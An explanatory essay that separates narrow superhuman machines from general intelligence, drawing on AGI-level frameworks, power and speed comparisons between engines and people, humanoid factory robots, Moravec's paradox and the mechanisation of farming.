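# Machines that exceed humans in strength, speed and sensing, and why this does not make them generally intelligent

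## What counts as superhuman, narrow and general

Tools and animals commonly exceed every human at something. People used oxen and horses for their strength, and dogs for their sense of smell, thousands of years before anyone built an engine. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than anyone alive. In a 2019 blog post, the Netherlands eScience Center, which develops software for researchers, used these cases to argue that "superhuman" only means better than a human, and that nobody feels beaten by a calculator. Engines, cars, reconnaissance satellites and chess programs also outdo people at particular things, and people still use them as tools.

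Such machines raise the question of why superiority of this kind, however large, does not by itself make a machine better than people in general. The question has become harder to dismiss since the arrival of general-purpose models, which are AI models trained broadly enough to attempt many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. But in September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man gave a definition,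 a test or a threshold.

A machine is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than every human under stated conditions. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic once someone has keyed in the numbers, but it cannot read a restaurant bill, notice a charge for an extra bottle, or decide whether to complain. A narrow system is a machine or program built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, and it remains narrow however well it performs them.

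### Performance and generality

The most widely used way to separate these ideas comes from a group at Google DeepMind. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine definitions of AGI and concluded that they involved two quantities, performance and generality. Performance (depth) is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality (breadth) is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

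At every level but the lowest, the machine is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. A program that writes English is compared with literate, fluent speakers of English, not with the world's population. A program that translates Finnish into Portuguese moderately well would beat nearly every adult alive but might still fall below the median of those who know both languages.

Performance and generality are separate axes, but judging how general a system is requires first choosing a level of performance. The chatbots of 2023 could attempt almost any written task, so they were general by a low standard. Morris and colleagues judged that they did at least as well as a median skilled adult on only some tasks, such as short essays and simple code. People who disagree about whether a model is "general" may be using different standards of performance.

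Crossing the two axes gives a table, which appears here in its revised form with a selection of the examples.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | people working through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
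| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | artificial superintelligence: not yet achieved |

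"Levels of AGI" classes AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, as superhuman narrow AI because it does one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, better than the world's top scientists. The chess engine Stockfish is in the same category because it plays only chess, and plays it better than any person. The paper calls its placements approximate, and some are debatable. For example, it puts AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's leading Go players, one level below its successor, AlphaZero.

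The table places the calculator at Level 0, below a mediocre chatbot, even though it outdoes everyone at arithmetic, because the table ranks AI systems and calculator software is not one. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) used "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in only one or a few domains, and he included both the pocket calculator and the protein-folding predictor. His usage suits a survey of machines better, since a machine such as a steam engine can be superhuman at its task without being an AI.

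The superhuman general cell was empty because no system performed at that level over most tasks. A general system is rated by its minimum performance over those tasks, so its best result does not raise its rating. In September 2023, when Morris and colleagues assigned the examples, they rated the leading language models as Emerging on most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. By their reckoning, no public system had reached even Competent AGI, and the leading models were four levels below Superhuman.

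Those placements are now a historical record, and the clearest change since then is in mathematics. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models on ten cognitive abilities worth ten points each, using tasks adapted from human psychological tests. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 4 out of 10 in mathematics and 27% overall, while GPT-5, from 2025, scored 10 out of 10 in mathematics and 57% overall. Yet both scored zero on storing new long-term memories, which nearly every person does all day. These results are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra, but they show an uneven, or "jagged", profile. The paper describes the models it tested as narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter on some specific tasks.

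### AGI and superintelligence

Most definitions of AGI describe an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones, but they disagree about which people. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults and think their Competent level fits most earlier definitions best. *From AGI to ASI* also uses Competent AGI as its standard, but describes it as roughly the level of the median human. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that shares several authors with the levels table, proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. That does not seem a good enough reason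 to give up on the term, since one can always name the sample, but it is a good reason to distrust any claim of AGI that does not name one.

A superintelligence must meet a higher standard than a superhuman machine, though people often use the terms interchangeably. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and Sotos adopts this definition. The word "virtually" allows for exceptions. In Sotos's illustration, a superintelligence beats people in 17 of 20 domains, while a savant beats them in two. *From AGI to ASI* requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks of human interest and explicitly rules out AlphaFold and AlphaGo, because each is superhuman in only one domain.

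"Better than 100% of humans" is also hard to measure. Claims of superhuman performance are easiest to verify on narrow tasks where people's results are recorded. In chess, for example, the strongest players are known and a program can play them. No such ranking exists for reasoning or social understanding, so a researcher has to test a sample. Burnell and colleagues note that any practical sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, and that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. Their strictest profile therefore uses the 99th percentile on every faculty, and even then they would want further scrutiny.

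### Physical tasks

Strength and speed of movement do not count toward AGI on most of these definitions, though eyesight does on some. Morris and colleagues hold that the ability to do physical tasks adds to a system's generality but is not a prerequisite for AGI. Robotics seemed to them to lag behind the rest of AI, and most of the definitions they reviewed already concentrated on cognitive work. They allow that a machine might need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world, in which case embodiment would matter for reaching AGI without being part of the definition. They do require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Visual processing does make up a tenth of their score, and speed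 at simple cognitive tasks another tenth.

Not everyone accepts this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition, one of those in the 2023 review, came with a set of trial tasks that included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires hands. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition confined to cognitive tasks is not general because it excludes abilities such as locomotion, and adds that human cognition is not general either. Burnell and colleagues take a middle position. Their ten faculties include perception and the control of a body or robot, but their detailed taxonomy omits touch, smell and temperature because the importance of these senses for intelligent behaviour is unclear.

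If AGI does not require physical tasks, a crane that lifts a thousand times what a person can lift is no progress toward it, and neither is a crane ten times stronger. Sensing is harder to classify. Burnell and colleagues mention that AI systems already have capabilities that people lack, such as perception by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. A machine with a sense that no human has is superhuman at using it by default, but that is very little evidence of what the machine can do with what it senses.

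### Degrees of generality

The levels table has five grades of performance above zero and only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call it a valuable starting point but insist that generality comes in degrees. They propose a scale from G.0 to G.5:

- G.0: the system can do no task in any domain.
- G.1: it masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot carry the ability over even to closely related domains.
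- G.2: it masters a closely related set of tasks that share a structure, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across different domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks.

AlphaGo is rated G.1, while a Waymo self-driving car is rated G.2 because driving combines several related tasks. The older table would put both in its narrow column, which hides this difference. ChatGPT-3.5 and Anthropic's later Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both rated G.3.

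As that last pair shows, a weaker and a stronger model can share a grade on the G-scale, because it grades breadth finely but uses the terms "mastery" and "successful" operation without fixing a percentile. The scale also requires a list of tasks to define "the majority of human cognitive domains". Morris and colleagues had the same problem, and conceded that they could not say which tasks make up generality or what share of them a system must pass. They guessed at a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, since individual people have gaps too. Mathematical definitions of intelligence try to avoid the problem by covering all computable problems, but the resulting quantity cannot be computed. For comparing actual machines, it is probably sensible to use both schemes, with the percentile for depth and the G-scale for breadth.

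### Three questions that run together

Arguments about superhuman machines often treat three questions as one, and the same evidence bears differently on each.

Narrow superiority is not general intelligence under any of the definitions above. Further measurement of Stockfish's chess could not change that, because the definitions concern other tasks. Whether a general-purpose model is generally intelligent does depend on testing, and finding things that people can typically do and the model cannot would show that it is not.

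Definitions only partly settle whether enough narrow abilities add up to general intelligence. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it, so a patchwork of specialists would qualify if it covered a wide enough range of tasks. But they also think it infeasible to prepare a system in advance for every possible use, so they treat learning new skills as essential, and a patchwork might lack that ability. Under the ten-part score of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system with full marks on nine abilities and nothing on long-term memory would get 90%, though they warn that its amnesia would still cripple it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds with a family of averages that increasingly penalise imbalance, so that strength in one ability compensates less for weakness in another. The way to find out whether the parts of a real system make up for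 each other's gaps is to build and test it.

Is narrow superiority evidence that general intelligence is coming? Answering this requires a forecast, and someone can say yes to it while answering no to the other two questions. A single machine's record at a single task is weak evidence, since calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades without developing into anything broader. Better evidence would include a history of whether earlier narrow machines led to broader ones and measurements of how much broader successive systems have become.

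## Machine power and speed measured against the human body

Strength is the easiest machine advantage to measure, because the same unit applies to people and engines. Power, the rate of doing work, is measured in watts. A healthy labourer can sustain about 75 watts over an eight-hour shift. An elite cyclist can hold about 440 watts for an hour, and track sprinters exceed 2,500 watts for a few seconds. The usual round figure for one person is 100 watts, which is a little high for a full day's work. During long efforts, muscle turns only about a quarter of the energy it uses into motion, so a person working at 100 watts must also get rid of some 300 watts of heat.

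James Watt needed a comparison of this kind in the 1780s, to tell mill owners how many horses a steam engine could replace. He reckoned that a horse walked a mill wheel of 12-foot radius round 2.4 times a minute while pulling with a force of 180 pounds:

180 × 2.4 × 2π × 12 ≈ 32,600 foot-pounds per minute

Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, settled on 33,000 foot-pounds per minute as one horsepower, which is about 746 watts. That equals the output of about seven and a half people working at 100 watts each. The machine ratings below are typical of large models.

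| Source of power | Mechanical power | People at 100 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Labourer, eight-hour shift | 75 W | 0.75 |
| Elite cyclist, one hour | 440 W | 4.4 |
| One horsepower | 746 W | 7.5 |
| Large farm tractor | 300 kW | 3,000 |
| Large excavator | 400 kW | 4,000 |
| Steam turbine in a large nuclear power station | 1,500 MW | 15 million |

Only part of the excavator's rated power goes into digging. Its engine can deliver 400 kilowatts at the shaft, but the hydraulic pumps and valves turn some of that into heat, and the machine uses more to lift its own arm and swing its own body. The engine also idles while the next lorry backs into place. If the bucket raises 9 tonnes of soil by 5 metres every 25 seconds, lifting the soil takes about 18 kilowatts on average, less than 5% of the rating. This figure excludes the additional power needed to break the ground.

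Human power output is also lower when only the lifting is counted. Someone who throws 4 kilograms of soil up 1.5 metres twelve times a minute does only about 12 watts of lifting, because most of the effort goes into moving the body and the shovel. On these assumptions, the excavator matches 4,000 people by engine rating, about 1,500 by lifting work and 450 by tonnes moved. Anyone who quotes one of these ratios should say which it is.

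Forging presses, which squeeze hot metal into shape, are not in the table because makers rate them by force. The largest exert roughly 800 meganewtons, the weight of about 80,000 tonnes. One person can exert a large force with a hydraulic jack by pushing a small piston a long way. But moving the press one centimetre at full force takes 8 megajoules, so a person working at 100 watts through a jack that lost no energy would need about 22 hours, far longer than the metal would stay hot.

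### Outside energy and simple control

Engines outdo muscle because their energy comes from outside the body. A litre of diesel fuel holds about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a good engine turns about 4 kilowatt-hours of that into motion. A labourer working at 75 watts delivers 0.6 kilowatt-hours in a shift, so an engine can do nearly seven shifts of mechanical work on one litre. Engineers can also scale a machine up with larger cylinders, higher pressures or more engines, but they can't do this with a body because it has to feed, carry and cool its own muscles.

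That extra power does not help decide what the machine should do. The operator of an excavator decides where the trench goes, watches for buried pipes, and stops when a colleague steps too close. A machine ten times as powerful would require the same decisions, and mistakes would do more damage.

Some control needs no person at all, and the steam engine had an early example in the centrifugal governor, which Watt adapted from windmills in 1788. It works as follows:

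1. The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two heavy balls on hinged arms.
2. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and rise.
3. The rising arms pull a sleeve up the spindle, and a linkage from the sleeve partly closes the steam valve.
4. The engine receives less steam and slows down. If it slows too far, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

In the simplest version, the balls settle at a vertical distance *h* below the pivot, where *h* = *g*/*ω*², *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *ω* is the rotation speed in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute *h* is about 25 centimetres, and at 66 turns it is about 20.5. A 10% rise in speed lifts the balls by more than 4 centimetres, which is enough to move a valve.

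The governor corrects an engine's speed more promptly and steadily than an attendant could, hour after hour. But it contains no knowledge of steam, of the mill, or of why a steady speed matters. It only adjusts the valve according to the engine's speed, following a relation the designer fixed in advance. If a loom catches fire, the governor will keep the engine running at the set speed. Controlling one quantity well, even better than a person could, is therefore no sign of understanding.

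### Speed of movement and speed of calculation

Vehicles get their speed from the same outside energy. The fastest sprinters briefly reach about 45 kilometres an hour. An ordinary car can travel at more than twice that speed for hours, an airliner cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, and the jet-powered car Thrust SSC reached 1,228 in 1997. These speeds also depend on prepared surfaces. Thrust SSC ran on a flat desert lake bed, trains need rails, and airliners need runways. Any healthy adult can climb a staircase faster than a car can.

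Computer hardware also runs faster than human nerves. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the peak firing rate of a neuron, about 200 times a second (200 hertz), with a processor clock of about 2 gigahertz, or two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, while light in an optical cable travels more than a million times faster.

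These comparisons are between components, and they do not show that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a brain. A person recognises a familiar face in about 0.3 seconds, long enough for at most 60 neuron firings in succession. A 2-gigahertz processor completes 600 million cycles in that time, yet for decades programmers could not make computers recognise faces reliably. The brain manages with so few steps because it has about 86 billion neurons working at once, each taking input from thousands of others. Clock rate measures only how long each step takes, not how much happens in each step or whether the steps amount to a good method.

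Given the same input, a fixed program on a faster computer goes through the same steps and reaches the same answer sooner. A payroll program on a computer a thousand times faster still calculates payroll, and if it contains an error, it still produces the wrong wages.

Programs that search until time runs out are a partial exception, because a faster computer lets them search further. Suppose a chess program must examine about six times as many positions for each extra half-move (one player's turn) it looks ahead. Making the computer ten million times faster then adds log(10,000,000)/log(6), or about nine half-moves. The program will play much better chess but still won't be able to do anything else. A general-purpose model can also use extra speed to take more steps before it answers, which may improve its results on many tasks, but it could already handle a wide range of tasks without the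 extra speed.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, defines a "speed superintelligence" as an intellect that could do what a human does, but faster. The term is easy to misread because this definition already assumes the whole range of human thought and only adds speed. At 10,000 times human speed, a mind with a doctoral student's abilities could do five years of thinking in under four and a half hours, though any laboratory experiments would take as long as before. Making a calculator 10,000 times faster would only let it do more sums.

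Bostrom contrasts speed superintelligence with "quality superintelligence", which can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. He thinks either kind could eventually lead to the other. The best case for speed leading to something more is that a fast enough mind could use its extra time to design a better one, but this argument applies only to a system that can already do research.

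### Robots on the production line

Factory robots combine strength, speed and precision. The largest robot arms on the market lift more than two tonnes, which no person can do. Small assembly arms return to the same programmed position thousands of times a day to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, a repeatability no person can match.

Repeatability is different from accuracy, which is how close the arm comes to the position that the task requires. An arm that always returns to the same point 5 millimetres to the left of a bolt hole is repeatable, but it will miss the hole every time. Engineers usually solve this by arranging the workplace so that fixtures hold each part in the same place, feeders deliver parts the same way up, and fences keep people out. In this controlled setting, the machine meets only the situations it was designed for. The engineers who build the line therefore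 supply part of the skill that a worker would need.

Robots of this kind are now very common. The world's stock of working industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, September 2026). Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 354,000 of them (59%) in China. The federation, the industry's association, forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

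People still greatly outnumber robots in manufacturing. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, or one for about 66 people (International Federation of Robotics, 2026). South Korea has the highest density, with 1,066 robots for every 10,000 employees, or one for about nine. These counts show how widely factories use robots, but they don't measure how much of the work the robots do or how hard that work is.

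The federation follows the international standard in defining an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". The generality this suggests depends on engineers as well as the robot. A robot that welds this year and stacks boxes next year does so because an engineer has given it new tools and a new program.

The work that stays manual tends to involve soft materials, loose tolerances or frequent changes. Wiring a car is a standard example, because a wiring harness is a floppy bundle of cables that lies differently each time. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* explains that small and medium-sized factories that often switch products still load and unload many of their machines by hand, since a fixed arm cannot adapt directly when the tooling changes. Screws can also cause trouble. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese report on humanoids entering factories,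 points out that the threads must line up before the screw turns, and that an experienced mechanic will adjust the angle by hand when a nut is slightly out of specification.

### Humanoid robots at factory work

Manufacturers hope that humanoid robots, with two arms and usually two legs, can take over some of this work in existing factories. Most car plants were designed for human bodies, and altering one for conventional automation can cost more than the robots themselves.

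Most comparisons published in 2026 put humanoids well behind human workers. UBTech, a large Chinese maker, told the Financial Times that its Walker S2 reaches 30% to 50% of a human worker's productivity. Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026) adds that this holds only for certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTech is aiming for 80% by 2027. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that someone still has to change the robot's hand when the task changes. In June 2026, the head of the sewing-technology company Aitu put its humanoid at 20% to 30% of manual efficiency. At a trade fair that spring, the robot took ten seconds just to bring a piece of cloth to the table.

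At ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a maker of wheel bearings, Kuavo humanoid robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, a skilled worker needs about 15 seconds, and fixed robot arms can cycle in as little as 10. The humanoids work at roughly 40% of the worker's pace, but ZhaoFeng uses them because they handle more than ten types of part, a modest range that a fixed arm would need refitting to cover. The fixed arm is the fastest of the three but has the narrowest range of tasks, while the worker has by far the widest range and is still faster than the humanoid.

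The robots' success rate is above 98%. At one part every 40 seconds, a robot handles 90 parts an hour, so a 2% failure rate would mean nearly two failures an hour that someone has to deal with.

In BMW's trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a robot called Figure 02 spent eleven months placing sheet-metal parts. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* calculates that it placed about one part every 50 seconds, based on published totals of 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours. BMW gave no human time for the same job, and carmakers hardly ever do. But in August 2026 Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, told the New York Times that the company's humanoids are "still slower than humans", as reported in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

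At least one result goes the other way. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot called the G2 that taps screw holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds per cycle and the robot took as little as 12.9, so at its fastest it produces about 40% more. Xinhua calls the G2 an "embodied AI" robot, not a humanoid, and machines have long done well at jobs like tapping holes in identical rigid parts. Still, the result shows that learned control does not have to make a robot slow.

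Output per hour is also not the whole comparison, because a robot can work longer. At 40% of a worker's pace, a robot that runs for 20 hours does as much as the worker does in eight. An analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets made a similar point about UBTech's target, arguing that 80% of human efficiency may be enough for a machine that takes no breaks or holidays. AGIBOT, another Chinese maker, has proposed a measure along these lines, which PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback* describes:

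effective work hours = active robots × autonomous hours × efficiency ratio

The efficiency ratio compares the work completed with a benchmark for the task. Ten robots that run for 16 hours at a ratio of 0.4 would score 64. If the benchmark is a human worker's output, that score equals eight eight-hour shifts of human work. A maker that chose an easier benchmark would get a higher score from the same robots.

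Nearly all of these figures come from companies that make, sell or are testing the robots, and none comes from an independent trial in which people and robots did the same job. The admissions of slowness are probably more reliable than the success rates, since a maker has little reason to understate its product's performance. Some people also doubt that the human shape is worth copying. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called humanoids a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", since simpler machines could do many repetitive jobs more cheaply. The International Federation of Robotics expects no mass adoption of humanoids as universal factory helpers in the near or medium term, though its members include makers of conventional robots.

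### Moravec's paradox

Robots handle cloth and loose screws poorly, while computers solve research problems in mathematics, roughly the opposite of what most people would have guessed. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox.

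Moravec's own explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been under pressure to see, move and handle things for hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities are highly refined and largely unconscious. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it, and they assume that what is hard for them is hard in general. This explains the surprise well, but the age of an ability cannot fully explain how hard it is for machines. Muscle power and running are ancient too, and engines surpassed them long before computers could play chess. The hard part for machines seems to be coordinating movement with what their sensors detect, especially when they touch something.

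A related explanation is that people cannot state the rules they follow. Experienced workers can often hear that a machine is running badly without being able to say what they heard. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and it is a serious obstacle to writing programs by hand. Machine learning partly solves this, because a system can learn from examples without written rules.

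But machines have fewer examples of physical work to learn from, because people have written down an enormous amount of their reasoning and recorded almost nothing about the forces in their fingertips. *New Labor Clocks In* estimates that a general-purpose model for robots would need tens of millions of hours of data from real machines, at least twenty times the roughly 500,000 hours available worldwide. By the same account, simulated data brings a model to a score of between 30 and 60, practice on training grounds raises it to about 80, and only data from the production line, with its oil stains, changing light and misplaced parts, takes the success rate above 98%. The account does not describe how these scores were measured, so the order of the three stages matters more than the exact numbers.

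Physical contact also leaves little room for error. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, since too much force deforms it and too little lets it slip. A robot that tears the cloth has to start with a new piece and can't just check its result and try again, as a program often can after a mistake in a calculation.

One objection to Moravec's paradox is that it rests on selected examples. People remember the tasks that are easy for a child and hard for a machine, or the reverse, and overlook the many that are easy or hard for both. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of tasks and measured how strongly human and machine difficulty are opposed. It is probably best to treat the paradox as a useful warning against judging a machine's abilities by human effort, rather than as a law about which tasks will be difficult for machines. Part of Moravec's original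 contrast has weakened. Xinhua reports that walking, visual navigation and route planning are becoming more mature, while grasping, turning and assembling objects remain harder, and a robot trained on one material may have trouble with an unfamiliar one.

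## Field and labour records of farm machines

Farms are harder for machines than factories because engineers cannot control the weather, the mud or the uneven growth of plants. Even so, American farmers have mechanised almost all the physical work of growing grain, but strawberry and apple growers still hire large crews every season to pick by hand.

### Hours of labour per bushel

In 1820 an American farmer with a walking plough, a sickle and a flail (a hinged stick for beating grain loose) needed 50 to 60 hours to produce an acre of wheat, according to *Agriculture* (2006), from Historical Statistics of the United States. The acre yielded about 20 bushels, so 100 bushels took 250 to 300 hours. Farming employed 72% of the country's workforce.

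The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) later published estimates for corn. Alston and Pardey's *Agricultural Productivity* uses them to compare 1910–14, when farmers already had horse-drawn machinery, with 1982–86.

| Corn | 1910–14 | 1982–86 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per acre | 35.2 | 3.1 | 11 times fewer |
| Bushels per acre | 26.1 | 103 | 4 times more |
| Hours of labour per 100 bushels | 135 | 3.0 | 45 times fewer |

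The 45-fold saving in the last row is the product of the two changes above it. Machines probably caused most of the fall in hours per acre, although herbicides also replaced a lot of hoeing. The rise in yield came mainly from better plant varieties, with help from fertiliser, irrigation and pest control. Crediting tractors and combine harvesters with the whole factor of 45 therefore overstates their effect about fourfold.

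The USDA dropped the series in 1986 because of doubts about its accuracy. Alston and Pardey think the figures came from expert opinion about good or average practice, not from a statistical sample of farms, and they recommend them only as a guide to long-term change. The figures also leave out the work of the people who built the tractors and refined the fuel. But errors of this kind are too small to explain a 45-fold change.

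Agriculture's share of the American workforce fell from 41% in 1900 to 16% in 1945, 4% in 1970 and 1.9% in 2000, according to *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005). In 2022, there were 2.6 million on-farm jobs, or 1.2% of U.S. employment, according to *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel, 2023). Kassel counts both full-time and part-time jobs, so her figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Agriculture's share fell partly because other industries grew.

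### Automatic steering and yield maps

Large grain farms now automate much of the driving, measuring and spraying as well as the heavy work. In early 2025, the *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) asked dealers in seed, fertiliser and pesticides what share of the farmland in their area used each technology. These are the averages from the 93 dealers who worked with field crops, alongside the 2023 averages.

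| Technology | Share of acres, 2023 | Share of acres, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite guidance with automatic steering | 77% | 74% |
| Yield monitor on the combine harvester | 72% | 66% |
| Automatic shut-off of sprayer sections | 64% | 60% |
| Camera detection of weeds on a sprayer | 2% | 5% |
| Driverless grain cart at harvest | 6% | 5% |
| Robotic weeding | 1% | 2% |

Different dealers answer each year, so a change of a few points may mean nothing. CropLife's *Precision Ag's Changing Landscape* (2026) reports much the same pattern in the 2026 survey, with guidance and yield monitors on most acres, and camera weed detection and driverless grain carts still mostly in single-digit percentages.

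Automatic steering works in four steps:

1. A receiver on the tractor times radio signals from at least four satellites. Each travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives a distance, and four distances are enough to solve for the receiver's three coordinates and the error in its own clock.
2. The result can be a metre or more out. A base station at a known point nearby measures the error in the same signals and transmits corrections, which reduce the tractor's error to two or three centimetres.
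3. The tractor's computer compares its position and heading with a line that the farmer has stored for that field.
4. The computer turns the wheels to reduce the difference, then repeats the comparison several times a second.

No driver can hold a line that closely for a whole day. Overlapping the last pass of a 12-metre implement by 60 centimetres wastes 5% of the seed, fuel and time, while an overlap of 3 centimetres wastes 0.25%. But like Watt's governor, the steering corrects only one kind of error. It will follow the stored line into a fallen tree unless someone stops it, so the driver usually stays in the cab. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer list less driver fatigue and more attention to the equipment among the benefits of automatic steering.

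Automatic steering spread quickly on American farms. Farmers used it on 5.3% of corn acres in 2001 and 58% in 2016, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. By 2023, 52% of midsize crop farms and 70% of large ones had it, the agency reported in *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Only about 22% of all American farms used any precision practices in 2025, down five percentage points from 2023, according to a USDA survey described in Ag Proud's *Farmers turn to the internet for input purchases and marketing* (2025). These figures are compatible because large farms work most of the land but small farms are far more numerous, so adoption rates should specify whether they count acres or farms.

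A yield monitor measures the harvest while the combine is moving. Grain strikes a plate near the top of the machine, and a sensor converts the force into a flow in kilograms per second. The computer then calculates:

yield = grain flow / (ground speed × cutting width)

If a combine moves at 2 metres a second, cuts a strip 9 metres wide and collects 20 kilograms of grain a second, the yield is about 1.1 kilograms per square metre, or 11 tonnes per hectare. Grain takes perhaps ten seconds to reach the sensor plate, so the software assigns each reading to a point about 20 metres behind the combine. The readings and satellite positions together make a yield map of the field.

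A yield monitor measures yield more finely than anyone in the cab could estimate by eye, but the resulting map cannot show whether a poor corner suffers from bad drainage, compacted soil or deer damage. Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer add that a farmer with a yield monitor does not necessarily make a map, and that the industry is far from making full use of the maps it has.

### Weeding by camera and laser

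Blanket ("broadcast") spraying covers a whole field with herbicide, whether or not weeds are growing there. A camera-guided sprayer tries to hit only the weeds. On John Deere's See & Spray, the best documented of these machines, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. Cameras along the boom, the long arm that carries the nozzles, photograph the ground ahead.
2. Onboard computers run a model trained on labelled pictures and mark the plants that it classes as weeds.
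3. The computers work out which nozzle will pass over each weed, and when.
4. That nozzle opens briefly and closes again.

At 15 miles an hour the sprayer covers 22 feet every second. If a camera photographs a weed three feet ahead of the nozzle, the machine has about 0.14 seconds to finish all four steps. The number of open nozzles also changes constantly, which can disrupt the flow of herbicide. Iowa State University Extension's *Precision Spraying Technology* (2024) recommends recirculating the liquid through the boom to keep coverage consistent.

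The largest performance figures come from the maker. John Deere (2025) reported that customers used See & Spray on more than five million acres in 2025 and cut their use of non-residual herbicide (the kind that kills weeds already growing) by nearly 50% on average. A year earlier, the company had claimed a 59% saving on just over one million acres (*See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024*, 2024). Weeds were a bigger problem in the wet season of 2025, and even a perfect machine would save less in a weedier field, so the lower figure does not mean that the cameras got worse.

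Field trials are a better test because they measure how many weeds survive. *Comparing herbicide application methods with See & Spray™ technology in soybean* found savings of 28% to 62% on herbicides applied after the weeds had emerged. Targeted spraying controlled at least 93% of the main weeds and was at most 1% less effective than broadcast spraying. In trials by the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture, the sprayer at its highest sensitivity was also generally comparable to broadcast spraying. Both findings depend on how the operator sets the machine, and *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with See and Spray* (2025) makes the same point about earlier trials.

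The savings are larger on fallow land, where every green plant is a weed. Montana State University's *Targeted Herbicide Applications in Montana Fallow Fields* reports savings of 71% to 92%, with weed control similar to broadcast spraying. That control was poor after one application, at 18% to 46%, and reached 78% to 88% only after the third, so matching broadcast spraying can still mean poor weed control.

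The maker's claim about yield is less well supported. Trials that John Deere commissioned from universities and other outside researchers found an average gain of two bushels of soybeans an acre, while *Comparing herbicide application methods* found slightly less crop damage and no increase in yield. Deere paid for some of the university trials, so a university's results are not necessarily independent of the company.

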